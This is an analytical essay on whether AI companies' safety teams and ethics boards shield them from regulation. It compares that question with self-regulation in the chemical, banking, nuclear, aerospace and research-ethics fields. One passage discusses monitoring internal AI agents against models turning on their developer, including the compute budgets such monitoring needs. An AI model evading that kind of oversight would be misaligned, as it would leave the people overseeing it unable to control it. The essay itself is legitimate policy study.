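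Safety bodies may have won developers some trust even if public trust is low, since it might have been lower without them. But if most people distrust a developer, its safety bodies can't have done much to protect it from regulation by winning public trust.

Google lost some trust by appointing a board of outsiders that was meant to earn it. On 26 March 2019, it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council's eight experts were to meet four times that year and advise on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One of them, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon withdrew. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had given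 any advice.

Critics objected to who was on the council, and some also to how little power it had, before it had done any work. The episode shows that announcing a board doesn't automatically make a company look better, and that its own employees may be the hardest audience to convince. It is weaker evidence about a quiet committee of managers, which few outsiders would notice and nobody would petition against. A company that wanted cover might conclude that it should avoid appointing famous people.

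Companies can also try to look safe by talking about safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. On the website, OpenAI's uses of "safe", "safety" and related words rose from 24 in 2021 to 687 in 2024, while its uses of "ethics" and related words rose from two to seven. Only 16 of the 424 articles contained any form of "ethics", and the one that used it most did so because of a new compliance officer's former title at Uber, "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer". OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text.

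These are raw counts, so part of the increase reflects OpenAI publishing more. The company already favored "safety" in 2019, when it used safety-related words 121 times and "ethics" twice. Counting words can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, probably because reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean a model's rule for choosing actions.

Wilfley and colleagues connect this vocabulary with ethics washing, and argue that companies favour procedural words like "safety" and "trust" over political ones. The argument has some merit, because a developer that talks about safety invites questions about its test results, which it can answer, and fewer about whether it should be making these decisions. But "safety" is easier to check than "ethics", because a critic can compare a safety claim with an accident. The study shows how OpenAI wants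 to be seen, but it didn't measure whether readers came to trust the company more.

Safety reports sometimes make readers who know the subject trust a developer less. OpenAI's safety staff produced the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which thezvi described in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as "screaming that things are horribly wrong, for those with ears to hear". Most customers will never read the card, but they may know that it exists and find that reassuring.

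Hiring a well-known critic may reassure people more than any document. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written for years about the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He worried, among other things, that his move would signal more endorsement than he felt and lead people to trust the company too much. Partly to prevent this, he wrote in the post that the chance of the technology destroying humanity's future was in double digits, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. Someone who read only that he had joined would have come away with nearly the opposite impression. His worry is good evidence that safety hires can produce unearned trust, though it is one thoughtful person's guess about his readers, not a measurement.

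### How companies use safety work in lobbying

A developer with a safety team can tell legislators that it is already addressing the problem, or that it knows from experience which rules would work. Yew and Judge (2025) examine both arguments in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They build on a 2003 article about file-sharing software, in which the legal scholar Tim Wu distinguished between using technology to avoid an existing law and trying to change the law, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies' evaluations and alignment methods now help them try to change the law.

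They describe the argument about evaluations as a loop. A company promises to add certain safeguards if tests show a model has reached a dangerous level, and it presents the tests as rigorous enough to support this promise. When someone proposes a binding law, the company says that the science of testing is young, so governments should fund more research and wait. The research makes the tests look more rigorous, which makes the voluntary promise look sufficient.

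AI companies have cited the immaturity of risk evaluation both to seek government help and to argue against overly prescriptive early laws. In a 2023 submission, OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risk "nascent" and urged the government to help develop it. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the science "nascent" when writing about SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. He argued that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

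The argument that safety tests are too immature to put into law is reasonable when applied to detailed rules. If the law required a particular test that turned out to be useless, developers would have to keep running it. But the same uncertainty weakens a company's assurance that its model is safe, because that assurance depends on the same tests. A legislator who hears this argument could ask why the tests are mature enough to justify a release.

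Yew and Judge's examples about the EU's AI Act have less to do with the work of safety teams. Google told the European Commission that privacy-protecting technologies would make it hard to comply with some of the draft's data rules, including one that would have given officials direct access to datasets. It also asked for an exemption for open-source software, which it called critical to innovation, and the final Act contains one. Many smaller developers wanted that exemption too, so it can't be credited to Google's letter alone.

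Yew and Judge acknowledge that a technology can protect people and still help a company resist regulation. They show that companies made these arguments but don't identify a legislator who dropped a rule in response.

The history of California's SB 1047 doesn't show lawmakers holding back from regulation because they trusted companies' internal safety bodies. OpenAI opposed the bill and preferred federal rules. Anthropic asked for changes, and after the legislature had made many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, neither of which amounts to trusting the companies. He also wanted rules with a better empirical basis, so the argument that the science is immature may have helped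 to persuade him.

More recently, Anthropic, which has a strong reputation for safety, has lobbied for limits on regulators. A draft federal bill it had been circulating privately in Congress leaked in October 2026. *AI #191*, by thezvi, described the bill as similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. According to *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, by Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk and show that nothing milder would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it.

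The draft would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to independent evaluation. That would have overridden most of the AI laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed. One clause listed halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but the leaked text didn't connect that clause to the provision that would have given it effect.

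Wiblin acknowledges that Anthropic had an understandable motive for limiting federal power, because parts of the Trump administration had been openly hostile to it. But that motive doesn't explain why states should lose their powers too. He suggests that state attorneys general could at least have been allowed to bring a case to the same court.

Nothing in these accounts shows Anthropic using its safety team to sell the bill, so the draft does not prove the cover argument. Once the draft was public, the company's reputation worked against it, leaving it with more to explain than a company that had never claimed to care about safety. Wiblin was disappointed because Anthropic presents itself as the developer that wants regulation. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on states, though apparently without letting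 states halt a model.

### When company policies become law

Safety bodies have also made regulation easier to write. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with help from the evaluation group now called METR. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires the largest developers to have such a framework, and the EU's code of practice calls for one from its signatories. One reason Anthropic gave for endorsing SB 53 was that it would formalise what leading developers already did.

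Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin that one of the main things a careful AI company can do is try out policies that regulators might later impose on everyone. His model is a campaign against cages for hens, funded by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he used to run. Campaigners asked grocers and restaurant chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies often agreed quickly, whereas a law would have had to overcome many opposing interests. Karnofsky estimated that companies had kept about half of these promises, perhaps more, and said campaigners returned to protest against companies that had not kept theirs.

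The egg campaign is evidence for company pledges only when they are combined with pressure, because protesters obtained the promises and then helped to enforce them. Karnofsky didn't present pledges as a replacement for law, and said he saw no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy.

A law based on company frameworks may also be weaker than one legislators would have written themselves. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, while SB 53 requires neither. A legislature that starts from the companies' documents tends to adopt their categories, so the law can easily omit harms that the developers left out, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

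Whether the frameworks raised or lowered the standard depends on what California would have done without them. If the alternative was a law as strong as SB 1047, they may have helped companies avoid stricter rules. But Newsom had already vetoed that bill, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law at all. In that case the frameworks led to more regulation, because legislators could require something companies had already shown was possible.

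### Warnings from inside

The public grew more alarmed in 2026 even as developers hired more safety staff, and those staff were part of the reason. This suggests that their main effect is not to reassure people. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that his case differed from earlier resignations because important staff who still worked at the company, including its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly endorsed his warning.

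The effect on voters was large and quick. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, reproduces figures from the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. About 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action. Another national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

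Legislators noticed too. Nate Soares, who has long campaigned against building superintelligence, arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but around six turned up during the meeting. They asked how much time was left and what they should do.

AI still ranked only 22nd on Shor's list of 39 issues, about level with crime, and people don't have to give anything up when they answer a poll. thezvi doubts that the whole shift would last once people had to weigh AI against other concerns. The Hugging Face breach had also alarmed people some weeks before Coxon resigned. Coxon wasn't on a safety team, but Hubinger's support, which carried weight because of his job, made the warning much harder to dismiss as one man's opinion.

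Hubinger also qualified his warning in a way that helped his employer. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes a follow-up in which he agreed with Anthropic's risk report that the risk from present models was low, and said his worry was the superintelligence that could result from AI improving itself. A legislator could take this as a reason either to act before the danger arrives or to leave today's products alone.

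thezvi argues that companies discourage current employees from discussing their fears about AI, mostly through social pressure, and that the most worried researchers often feel they have to resign before they can talk. That makes it unlikely that companies encourage such warnings to make their products sound powerful or to get rules that would burden smaller competitors, as some people suspect. It also means that safety staff add less to the pressure for regulation than they might if they could speak freely.

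The claim that looking safe reduces pressure applies better to recruits and employees. AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who could work elsewhere, and according to Wiblin, the companies fear that staff will decide their employer is the bad guy. A respected safety team helps to prevent this. Carlsmith wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety, and Karnofsky counts a recruiting advantage among the rewards that might push other companies to be more responsible. But people who join because of a company's attitude to safety also sign petitions and object to policies, so the company may be reducing outside pressure at the expense of more pressure from its own staff.

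Whether easing pressure from investors harms the public depends on what they want. They often want faster growth, and easing that pressure wouldn't harm the public. But some of OpenAI's investors questioned its plan for an adult mode, and if a safety board had reassured them, the product might have gone ahead.

Overall, the evidence is weakest for the premise that looking safe reduces pressure from voters and legislators. Companies have tried to use their safety work to reduce that pressure, but the clearest sign of success is that an argument about immature science may have influenced one veto. Meanwhile, the developers' own policies became the basis of laws in California and Europe, and their staff helped make AI a political issue. Some successes would be harder to detect, since nobody reports on a bill that a reassured legislator never wrote. The premise may therefore have been truer in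 2023, when few voters were paying attention, than it is now.

### Would the lost pressure have prevented more harm?

The last premise is untested, because nobody has measured the harm that safety bodies prevent or the harm that stronger rules would have prevented. The answer depends heavily on how strong those rules would have been. Someone who expects Congress to pass something close to Anthropic's leaked draft has little reason to give up a useful safety team for it.

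Safety work and outside pressure can also reinforce each other, as they did after the Hugging Face breach, although the premise assumes that one comes at the expense of the other. Public alarm gave OpenAI's management a reason to pay for much more monitoring of its agents, and the company had people who knew how to build it. Management might have refused the cost without the alarm, and without the staff it could have promised monitoring but would have struggled to deliver it. If pressure usually works through people inside the company, the same amount of pressure will produce less safety at a company with a weak safety team.

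AI safety researchers have discussed a scenario in which a careless developer faces no pressure and only ten of its roughly 1,000 researchers take seriously the danger that its models will turn against it. The ten have little influence, so they can only add safeguards that are cheap and don't get in anyone's way. They might review the activity of internal AI agents after the fact, or gather evidence that would convince others of the danger.

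Optimists think the ten could obtain perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, because some of their projects would be useful to colleagues. Sceptics put it at 0.3%, and suspect that every worthwhile safeguard inconveniences others. If monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a task uses, as OpenAI's does, 3% of the company's computing power would be enough to monitor 15% of its work, and 0.3% would be enough for 1.5%. The ten could do some good by monitoring only the most dangerous projects, or by using methods that need less computing power. But protection on the scale that OpenAI introduced after the breach requires management to provide the computing power.

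### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, published an open letter urging safety-minded researchers to quit frontier AI companies. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to those he had trained and those who had built on his work. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety efforts inside the companies weren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

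Bengio also warned about self-deception. For years, he said, he had minimised colleagues' arguments that AI was dangerous, because he needed to believe that his work was harmless. Today's researchers have even more reason to avoid asking whether their work is harmful. An interviewer in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* noted that Anthropic's stock-market listing had made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires.

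Bengio's case for leaving fits badly with the cover argument, because he doesn't expect governments to regulate AI sufficiently in time. If he is right, safety teams can't be preventing much useful regulation, and the reason to leave must be that researchers would achieve more elsewhere. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was open about wanting recruits, and readers should allow for that interest, as they should for a company's interest in keeping its staff.

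Other critics of safety jobs at AI companies go further and argue that the work does net harm, because it can speed up the AI race even if it never reassures legislators. Methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it easier to sell, which brings in money for building the next one. Safety teams also attract idealistic engineers who would otherwise have stayed away, and some of them end up making models more capable. Over time, their colleagues' views and their own shares in the company may change what they believe.

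The critics are right that safety research often improves the product, but that also gives a company a reason to adopt it. A safeguard that brings in no revenue, such as protection against an employee stealing the model, isn't open to that criticism, but a company will be less eager to pay for it.

Karnofsky gave the strongest case for staying. He argued that many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted to see a careful competitor drop out. He guessed that if everyone who shared his worries left, progress would slow only slightly and the remaining companies would take over most of the money and talent. He would welcome the slower pace but thought the overall result would be worse. Karnofsky has a large conflict of interest, because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. His claim about other developers dates from 2025, before the leaders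 of rival companies endorsed a slower pace. If they meant it, some of them may be less eager to race than he assumed.

The argument about replacements is more convincing for one researcher than for a whole profession. Suppose a researcher prevents ten units of harm a year at a company, and a replacement would prevent seven. If the researcher could prevent five units by working for an outside evaluator, leaving would be better, because the company would lose only three. Now suppose a hundred people leave in the same month, the company runs out of good candidates, and each replacement prevents only two units. The company then loses eight units for each person who leaves, which is more than the five that person prevents elsewhere, so the departures increase harm overall.

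But Bengio wants everyone to follow, and a mass departure would have effects that these numbers don't include. It would delay the company's work and could alarm the public far more than Coxon did alone. Its value would depend on how quickly governments or staff at rival companies responded, because the company would still have its models but fewer people who could control them.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton thinks the public won't support a slowdown while it can't see what is happening inside the companies. A former insider who knows which questions to ask may help METR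 more than another outsider could, so his move shouldn't be counted simply as a loss to safety work.

Carlsmith chose the opposite course. He believes Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but says this doesn't settle whether he should work there, since a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. The debate often conflates these two questions. He also tried to limit the damage to his independence. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work for the company, but he can write freely about everything else as long as he speaks only for himself. He said that if he found he could no longer write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

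Staff who stay could also organise. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points out that American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. Whistleblower protection and the staffing of safety teams could count as working conditions. So could self-improving AI, since it would take over the researchers' jobs. Staff at two companies could agree to refuse a dangerous project as long as both groups refused, which would address the fear that a competitor will go first. Executives who made the same deal might break competition law.

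The blogger admits that such a deal might be borderline legal, and employees who strike over a purely ethical demand can still lose their jobs. Their main protection is that they are hard to replace. This may not last, because the companies are already giving their models a growing share of AI research.

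## What have comparable bodies achieved in other industries?

Bengio and Karnofsky disagree about safety jobs at AI companies partly because nobody has measured how much harm the people in those jobs prevent. Other industries have had voluntary codes, risk officers and ethics boards for decades, and some of these industries keep good records of what went wrong. Chemical plants report their emissions, for instance, and banks report their losses. Researchers have used these records to compare companies with and without such codes, officers or boards.

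### The chemical industry's voluntary code

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check.

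King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that plants reported to the US government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. The companies that joined already polluted more than similar companies, and they improved no faster after joining. In one comparison, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, but only about 2 points among members. The trade association that ran the program hadn't expelled any company for failing to meet its code.

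The evidence that members did worse than others is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. In King and Lenox's main analysis, the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, also found a harmful effect. After trying to correct for which companies choose to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across their sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline at that rate.

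King and Lenox suggest how a safety code could have this effect. Membership made careless companies look like careful ones, and a member that had an accident could argue that it had followed accepted practice. With less to fear from critics, a member could spend less on cleaning up, and the code would then be cover in the full sense.

By contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covers much the same industry over the same years, found that members had fewer accidents. One of its methods put the reduction at 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. This estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affects a firm's accident rate only by pushing it to join, which is doubtful because a firm that expects inspectors may also improve its safety. A second method, which matches plants with similar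 characteristics but can't correct for unrecorded differences, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% from the same starting point.

If both sets of results are right, the code reduced accidents while leaving routine pollution unchanged or worse. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas a steady leak mostly harms neighbours. Ethics staff at technology companies have similarly said that most of their influence is limited to problems that are also product defects.

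Investors seem to have found the chemical industry's Responsible Care code reassuring. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) tracked chemical firms' share prices in the five days after an accident at another firm. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of firms with operations in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The improvement was in the response to accidents at member companies, and non-members' shares benefited as much as members'. Fading memories of Bhopal didn't explain the change.

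Whether this counts as cover depends on what investors were worried about. The later evidence suggests they were partly right to relax if they feared more accidents, but they were wrong if they took the code as a sign that members polluted less.

In 2005, the association required members to get certified by an outside body, the kind of reform King and Lenox had hoped for. It doesn't appear to have helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. One plausible explanation is that certifiers check whether a company has the right management system, and a company can have one without emitting less.

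| Study | Plants and years | Outcome | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions of members | No faster improvement, perhaps slower | Members may have reported emissions more carefully |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions of members | 15.9% higher | Relies on a statistical correction for which firms join |
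| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents at members' plants | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants | The two methods differ more than fourfold |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | None discernible | Could miss a small effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | None significant | Accidents are rare, so small effects are hard to detect |

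The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, a reader can't tell whether the code contributed to the cut. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in the period King and Lenox studied, so members could have reported a large reduction even though they had done no better than non-members.

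### Regulators in the background

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep voluntary promises. It covers American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to find, report and correct their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment.

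These two findings are more consistent than they seem. A company that signs up because an inspector is threatening it mainly wants the inspector to go away, and signing may achieve that. If regulators are watching the whole industry, a company that volunteers has more reason to keep its promises, because it knows they will still be watching next year. Plants with poor records, where the public most needed self-regulation to work, were also less likely to keep their promises.

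The study can't fully separate the effect of a promise from the character of the companies that make it. A plant that volunteers when nobody is threatening it may already have decided to improve. Even so, Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in a 1994 book that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of an accident. Plant managers had reason to worry if they ignored it. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered the plant to shut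 down.

Rees's evidence comes from a single industry with no comparison group, and the commission was tightening its own rules in the same years. The industry was also unusual in having few operators and regulation that limited competition between them, so one company lost little by helping another run its reactors safely.

### How senior the responsible person is

Banks appoint risk officers to stop traders and executives from taking bets that usually pay off but occasionally ruin the company. A bank can also appoint one to satisfy its regulators and leave the real power with the trading desks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to find out which was more common. They built an index for 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. The index measured how important the risk officer was within the bank,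 for instance whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how closely the board oversaw risk.

During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets, and smaller losses on the worst 5% of trading days for their shares. From 1995 to 2010, a bank with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

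A cautious bank might choose both a powerful risk officer and safe investments, in which case the officer would deserve little of the credit for the bank's lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, but they accept that a bank could still respond to a scare by strengthening its controls and selling risky assets at the same time. One of their results also suggests that a bank's general attitude to risk matters a great deal. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the following decade.

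In ordinary years, the well-controlled banks earned their shareholders no more than other banks did. A powerful risk officer can therefore look like a waste of money for a decade before proving useful, and a chief executive who stays for five years may never see the benefit.

The best evidence on the effect of giving someone clear responsibility comes from workplace diversity programs. In *Best practices or best guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined federal workforce records for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with information on when each adopted particular diversity measures. Training managers to be less biased and grading them on diversity did least to change who became a manager. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. Making a committee or staff member responsible for progress had the broadest effect.

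A diversity committee raised the odds that a manager was a white woman by about 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%. If a quarter of a company's managers were white women, a 19% rise in the odds would bring their share to about 28%.

Kalev believes that companies go wrong because "people think the solution is just to reverse the cause", as she put it in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Diversity Training Doesn't Work*. If prejudice causes the problem, they buy training against prejudice. But training has little effect when nobody has to answer for the results. In the 708 workplaces, training and mentoring worked better where someone was responsible, and some measures worked better at companies that had to meet federal affirmative action rules. The main doubt is again whether the measures caused the gains, since a new chief executive who cares about diversity may both appoint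 a committee and promote more women.

### Safety staff at NASA and Boeing

Accident investigators study far fewer organisations than economists do, but they can read the emails and question everyone involved. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, an independent board spent months examining how NASA had handled the danger. A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch. While the crew was still in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers didn't pursue the requests. In effect, the managers expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone had to show that it was safe.

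NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but raised few objections. The board traced this partly to how NASA organised and funded them. The shuttle's safety staff were supposed to challenge the managers of the shuttle programme, but they depended largely on that programme for their funding. NASA's head of safety in Washington could set policy and give advice but didn't run the safety work on the shuttle. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a commission had recommended a stronger, more independent safety office. NASA created the office but didn't give it control of the shuttle's safety work.

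The Columbia board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of the board's models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the programme.

At Boeing, the safety reviewers had legal authority from the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and decided their promotions. In 2018 and 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

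In 2020, the Democratic majority of a House committee reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the agency didn't hear of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

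Boeing later reorganised the unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere. But an expert panel told the FAA in 2024 that the company could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. Boeing's directors had also been poorly placed to notice a problem. A Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue them in 2021, partly because the board had had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

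Investigators look at organisations that failed, which limits what we can conclude from their reports. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions without losing a crew between Challenger and Columbia, with its safety staff organised in much the same way. The staff's dependence on the shuttle programme's budget helps explain why they said so little in 2003, but one disaster isn't enough to calculate how much a separate budget would have reduced the risk.

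### Research ethics committees

Universities and hospitals have the longest experience of boards that can stop a project before it starts. In the Tuskegee study, American government doctors watched hundreds of black men go without treatment for syphilis from 1932 to 1972. A panel of experts reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. It ended after a former government employee gave the story to a journalist. In 1974 Congress passed a law that led to today's requirement that federally funded researchers get approval from an institutional review board before they experiment on people.

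These boards can veto studies, but there is very little evidence on how well they protect participants. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found none that had measured this. Most of the studies dealt with costs, delays and disagreements between boards. When researchers submitted the same low-risk study to 43 boards at veterans' hospitals, one board exempted it from review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too dangerous.

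The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested three commercial boards more directly in 2009 by submitting a proposal for a fake study of an invented surgical gel. Two boards rejected it as too risky. The third approved it and closed within months, after the Food and Drug Administration had restricted its work. Such a test is inexpensive, and it shows whether a board judged correctly in a way that its ordinary record doesn't, because the investigators already know the right answer.

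Abuses on the scale of Tuskegee seem to have become much rarer in the United States since the 1970s. Review boards may deserve some of the credit, along with lawsuits, better training and greater public suspicion of doctors. Outside enforcement has sometimes been severe. After a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, the government suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. But in 2023, the GAO reported that the main federal office overseeing about 2,300 boards was carrying out only three or four routine inspections a year.

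### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with outside experts in technology, policing and civil liberties. In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and noted that it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Axon accepted the advice and announced that it wouldn't sell face matching on its cameras for the time being.

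This was a real commercial decision, and Axon publicly credited the board with it. But Axon gave up fairly little. It wasn't withdrawing an existing product, San Francisco had just banned its own police from using face recognition, and California's legislature was considering a ban on it in body cameras. Axon might have waited even without the board.

The board's second major test was over drones armed with Tasers, which the chief executive, Rick Smith, badly wanted. In spring 2022, a majority of the board voted against even a limited trial. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Smith then announced a plan to develop the drones for schools, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. After several days of public criticism, Axon paused the project, and nine board members resigned.

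The board's members were well known, could publish their views and could talk directly to the chief executive, but these advantages did not give them control over an announcement. They influenced the outcome only by objecting in public and leaving. Similarly, the advisers who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode had more effect after their warning reached the press. The board members could resign only once, and Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council. The 2019 decision held for about six years, until police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025.

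### The conditions that recur

Outside enforcement has the best support. Plants regulated under the Clean Air Act kept their promises more often when regulators were watching, nuclear operators knew that the commission could close their plants, and diversity measures worked better at some companies with federal obligations. But Responsible Care's certification, which also brought in outsiders, had no measurable effect, so an outsider alone isn't enough. The nuclear commission could punish a plant for how it ran. It probably matters a great deal whether the outsider examines results and whether the company faces consequences for bad ones.

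The economist Andrew King, who worked on both the emissions study and the share price study, gives a similar list in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He thinks effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, judge compliance clearly and impartially (often through third parties), and give members a forum for revising the rules. King writes that his research helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later studies of certification make that claim look optimistic, at least for emissions and accidents.

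The next factor is direct access to the top of the organisation. The banks with senior risk officers and attentive directors came through the crisis better, while Boeing's board had no committee that would have heard about the simulator test. Access was not enough at Axon, where the chief executive could listen to the ethics board and then do what he wanted.

Making a specific person or committee responsible measurably changed who became a manager. This works only if whoever is responsible has some control over the result. NASA had a clearly identified head of safety, but that official didn't run the safety work on the shuttle.

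The evidence on control of budget and pay comes almost entirely from disasters, so it is statistically weak. The closest thing to a measurement is Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which counts a risk officer's pay as a sign of standing. They also cite earlier research in which mortgage lenders that gave the risk manager a larger share of top executives' pay made loans with lower default rates. But high pay doesn't guarantee independence, because a risk officer whose bonus depends on this year's profits has a reason to approve the trades that produce them.

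Nobody has compared the effects of these four conditions, and they tend to occur together. A bank that pays its risk officer like a top executive, for example, will usually also let that officer speak to the board. An organisation that meets more of the conditions therefore won't necessarily have fewer accidents.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The largest difference is in measurement. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because American law requires plants to report their emissions every year, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers report test scores and some incidents, but no one has a yearly figure for the harm a model does. Even a well-designed review board at an AI developer could fail for years without anyone having the data to notice.

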